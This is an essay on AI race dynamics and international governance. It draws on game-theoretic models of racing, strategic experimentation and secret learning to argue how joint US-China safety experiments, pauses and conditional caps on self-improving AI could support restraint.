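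The difference in risk arises because the companies compete for the prize and because each company bears only part of the danger it creates. Gan estimates how much each cause contributes by removing them one at a time. Competition for the prize accounts for 65% of the difference on average, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

Without a contest, a company in the model would accept another month's delay if this reduced the cumulative hazard by about 0.0075. (A cumulative hazard of 0.01 is roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe.) Racing companies would require a reduction of 0.083, about 11 times as much. Companies in the model already know how dangerous AI is, so a joint experiment could not close that gap by providing this information.

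These figures describe a scenario and do not estimate real risks. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then sets the strength of the contest so that companies choose to race at that speed. The contest therefore accounts for whatever part of that speed the other forces in the model do not.

In the model, if every company immediately published its discoveries about AI capabilities, no company could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan treats this as an ideal case because real publication comes with delays and omissions. A joint experiment, however, deliberately limits spillover so that the leader will agree to take part, and this preserves the lead that the parties are racing for.

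### Who pays for an answer that everyone can use?

Because all the parties see the result of a joint experiment, each may prefer to let the others pay for it. Economists study this problem in models of strategic experimentation. In one by Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris (1999), several people repeatedly divide their effort between a familiar option and a risky one whose value nobody knows. Each person experiments too little because they can wait and learn from the others' results, which everyone sees. This is partly offset because someone who experiments today and gets good news may encourage the others to experiment tomorrow.

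Godfrey Keller, Sven Rady and Martin Cripps (2005) study a version in which the risky option either never pays or pays at random intervals, so one success proves that it works. Suppose the familiar option pays 1 a year, and the risky one, if it works, pays 20 about once every ten years. Money a year from now is worth 10% less than money today. Someone working alone should give up once repeated failure has lowered the chance that the risky option works to one-third. Two people who share their results should continue until the chance falls to one-quarter, because each experiment informs both of them. But if each considers only their own interests, neither continues below one-third. They also learn more slowly before reaching that point, because each leaves some of the experimenting to the other.

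In the earlier example, a conclusive test was worth 10 to X and 10 to Y, because it let them split the 20 they saved by not racing. If the test costs 12, neither state will pay for it alone, although together they would gain 8. If it costs 8, either could pay for it and still gain 2, but each would rather gain 10 by letting the other pay. Suppose they decide separately, and each funds the test with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between funding it and not. That probability is 20%, so the test takes place only 36% of the time.

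X and Y can largely avoid this problem by splitting the cost in the same agreement that sets the test's design. Early experiments would also be cheap for a government, as the estimate of $16.5 million for computing in the research contest suggests. Models and secrets are more awkward to contribute than money. Each state would like to study the other's newest model and offer an old one of its own, so the agreement should specify what each side contributes.

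### Learning in secret before a bargain

A party can also run its own test first and keep the answer to itself. Gibilisco and colleagues model two states in a dispute. One makes an offer, and the other either accepts it or goes to war. At first neither knows how strong the second state is, but the second state can spend resources to find out. The first state can't see the answer or whether the second state looked for it.

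Suppose the prize is worth 100 and war costs each state 15. The second state's chance of winning lies between 30% and 70%, with every value equally likely. Its expected payoff from war is 50 − 15 = 35. If the first state believes the second state has learned nothing, it offers 35.

That offer makes secret learning as attractive as possible, because a state that finds 35 only just acceptable is the most likely to change its mind when it learns more. In this example, the information is worth 5 to the state, since half the time it would discover that war is worth more than 35, on average 10 more.

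| Cost of secret learning | Does the second state learn? | First state's offer | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.25 | Always | 45 | 25% |
| 3 | Usually | About 40 | 34% |
| Just under 5 | About 80% of the time | Just above 35 | Almost 40% |
| Above 5 | Never | 35 | None |

War is therefore most likely when the cost of learning is moderate. As the cost rises towards 5, the second state learns less often, which makes war less likely, but the first state also offers less, which raises the chance of war by more. Above 5, the second state does not learn and accepts the offer.

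In the model, secret learning can prevent a war as well as cause one. If uncertainty is large compared with the costs of war, the first state may make a low offer that an ignorant opponent would refuse but that an opponent may accept if it has secretly discovered its own weakness.

A company can test its own model cheaply, so rivals should assume that it already has. A large experiment on whether AI research accelerates itself costs more, and may fall in the range where neither side can tell whether the other has run one. A joint experiment helps by leaving less to discover. If it narrowed the range of possible strengths to between 40% and 60%, secret learning would be worth at most 2.5. A state that had to pay 3 for it would no longer invest in it, and the risk of war would fall from 34% to zero. For this to work, X and Y should hold the joint test before they bargain and before either has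 invested in a secret version.

### Stopping when a rival may not

Information about danger matters most when a party would stop if its rival stopped too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies whose technology advances steadily until they stop for good. Until both have stopped, there is a risk of a disaster that destroys both companies' profits, and that risk depends on the more advanced company's technology. After both stop, they keep earning money from what they have built. Both know the risk from the beginning.

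While the risk is low compared with the profit from further progress, each company continues regardless of what its rival does. Once the risk is high enough, each would rather stop if the other stops too. If the companies see each other's decisions immediately, they never go beyond a certain level of technology, because a company that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop as well.

This fails if companies are too slow to learn that a rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which racing leads to disaster after one year on average, if the unit of time is a year. If a company takes more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped, both may race until disaster. With faster detection, both eventually stop, so even slow monitoring is enough in this example when the companies trust each other to be rational.

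The result changes if each company fears that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. If each puts the chance that its rival would ever stop at only 8%, and a stop takes about three years to notice, the companies may still stop together at the start, but they may also race forever. If it takes one year, they always race. The faster detection makes things worse because each company is tempted to continue until it has seen the other stop. If it takes about six months, stopping first can become worthwhile, since a rational rival would follow soon enough. If each company puts the chance that its rival would ever stop below roughly 5%, no amount of monitoring helps.

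Judging by the model, a joint experiment could contribute to restraint in two ways. One is by showing that the danger is high enough for stopping to make sense. In the example, further progress raises a company's profits at a rate of 50% a year, so a company will consider stopping only if it thinks racing causes a disaster at least once every two years on average. A company that expects one every three years will continue regardless. If a test convinced it to expect one every year, it would become willing to stop alongside its rival.

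A joint experiment would also help by putting the participants' observers in each other's laboratories, where they would notice sooner if development stopped or resumed. But they would have to notice quickly, because a modest improvement in monitoring can do harm when trust is low. They would also have to monitor the whole programme, because a company could stop the work they can see and continue elsewhere.

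### Is a "CERN for AI" a distraction?

Some advocates of binding limits on AI think that shared research is the wrong priority. They argue that the main obstacles to safety are a lack of enforcement and political will, so more research will not change what companies do. A new international laboratory would trail the leading companies by perhaps two or three generations of models unless those companies paused. Merging them all into one laboratory would avoid this problem, but their leaders would resist. These critics would prefer that governments first agree on red lines, or things that no AI developer may do, and then create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. They note that governments similarly settled the principle behind the European AI Act and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer before many of the technical details.

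The criticism applies most strongly to proposals to create a new developer. A European laboratory that tried to catch up would spend most of its money repeating what companies had already done, and its members would still need a way to restrain those companies.

This argument is weaker against joint experiments, because testing a model requires access to it, not the ability to build a better one. Outside evaluators have studied frontier models they could never have afforded to train. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed independent safety evaluators who would work within AI companies, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. They could stay close to the frontier without leading a race to it, but only while the companies let them in. Some safety research needs even less access, as Ho and colleagues noted.

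Red lines need measurements, just as licensing AI by its level of risk does. An experiment that showed whether AI was rapidly improving itself would make it easier to write a rule against rapid self-improvement and to check compliance.

The critics are right that a result doesn't force anyone to act. Diplomats also have limited time, and a government that dislikes restrictions could delay them by calling for another experiment whenever a decision was near. X and Y can guard against that delay by setting a date for the decision before the experiment begins. If the danger is already clear to both, they should skip the experiment and negotiate.

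### What governments and companies say about slowing down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace of AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Besides the evaluators, Amodei proposed safety standards coordinated among the leading developers and closer international cooperation. Kanchwala (2026), in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, reports that Amodei later proposed a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He and Altman both said their companies had slowed internal development, and Altman said this had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage.

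One company's restraint may achieve little by itself. In Gan's model, when one company adopts the cooperative pace, the others slow only part of the way. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race. Even if every company had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, the modeled chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

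President Trump opposes a slowdown. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that in September he dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax" and said the United States must beat China. On 19 November he told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would control or stifle AI. News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports that he also called the technology "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed careful management.

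China's government has also criticised the calls for a slowdown, but for different reasons. Its Foreign Ministry said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. As Lim and Kok explain, Beijing says it takes safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. Amodei gave it grounds for suspicion by writing in his essay that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger", and by calling for tighter export controls. The state newspaper Global Times called his proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

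President Xi presents cooperation as a way to widen access. The Daily Jagran (2026) quotes him saying in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". At the November summit, he urged the United States to work with China on AI security risks and on keeping the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

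These positions rule out a general slowdown for now, but they leave some room for evidence. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, called development "paramount" and would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that developers may not know beforehand when a model will cross its limits. These remarks, as Kanchwala reports them, are the views of senior experts and may not be official policy. But applying Gao's rule would require a test, and either country would find a joint test harder to dismiss as a trick.

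Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that "little will change" in the competition, because companies on both sides will keep pressing for an advantage. On present evidence, a joint experiment would at first run beside the race. Whether it ever slowed the race would depend on what the parties had agreed to do with the result.

### Linking a result to restraint

The simplest way to link the experiment to the race is to pause the race while the experiment runs. If the research contest lasts six months, X and Y could agree not to train stronger models during that time. They could keep selling their current models, much as the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model earn money after stopping. The pause would therefore delay new profit without ending their current income.

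X would worry that Y might continue in secret. The damage would depend on how soon X noticed. If noticing took two months, X could lose about two months of its lead. It might accept that risk if it was a year ahead, but not if it was three months ahead.

A pause also delays research less than it appears to, because companies can keep installing chips during it. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, and doubling it makes research about 1.4 times as fast. X and Y would therefore make up some of the lost time after a six-month pause. Progress would also be more abrupt when they resumed, so they might agree to restart gradually.

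Fudenberg and Koh's main results assume that a company that stops cannot start again, but a company that pauses can. They note that the ability to resume could help sustain an early agreement, because each side would know that cheating would restart the race. It could also keep both sides racing past the point where they would otherwise have stopped. X and Y should fix the pause's end date in advance. Otherwise, the side that gained more from the pause could prolong it by disputing the result.

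Alternatively, they could keep racing during the test but promise restraint if it has a particular result. Suppose A wants a cap on automated research, and B would lose 30 under the cap. A thinks there is an 80% chance that such research accelerates itself, and would value the cap at 30 if it does and at nothing if it doesn't. An unconditional cap is then worth 24 to A, so A would not gain enough to compensate B.

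Now suppose the cap takes effect only if a conclusive joint test shows acceleration. The cap is still worth 24 to A. B puts the chance of that result at only 20%, so it expects the cap to cost it 6. Any payment from A to B between 6 and 24 would therefore leave each better off by its own estimate.

If the test shows acceleration, B will face the full cost of 30 and will want to withdraw. The third-party deposit suggested earlier would have to exceed 30 to prevent this. B might agree to such a deposit more readily before the test, while it still expects to get it back without having to accept the cap.

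The kind of limit matters as much as the condition. Suppose X's best model scores 100 on some measure of capability, Y's scores 90, and both would otherwise gain 20 a year. With a speed limit of 5 a year, they would be at 110 and 100 after two years. Beijing would object that X had kept its lead, a complaint it already makes about slowing down. With a ceiling of 105 instead, both would reach it within a year, and Washington would find it hard to accept Y catching up.

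A narrower limit might avoid part of this conflict. X and Y could agree not to let AI systems run the whole cycle of designing and training their successors if the joint test showed that this cycle accelerates itself. People could still use AI to help develop AI, so Y would remain free to catch up by ordinary means. X would give up the fastest way to extend its lead, but everyone else would give up that method too. Gao could regard this as a limit on a dangerous kind of system, and Trump could describe it as managing a bad element. Each government would still have to let someone check its compliance.
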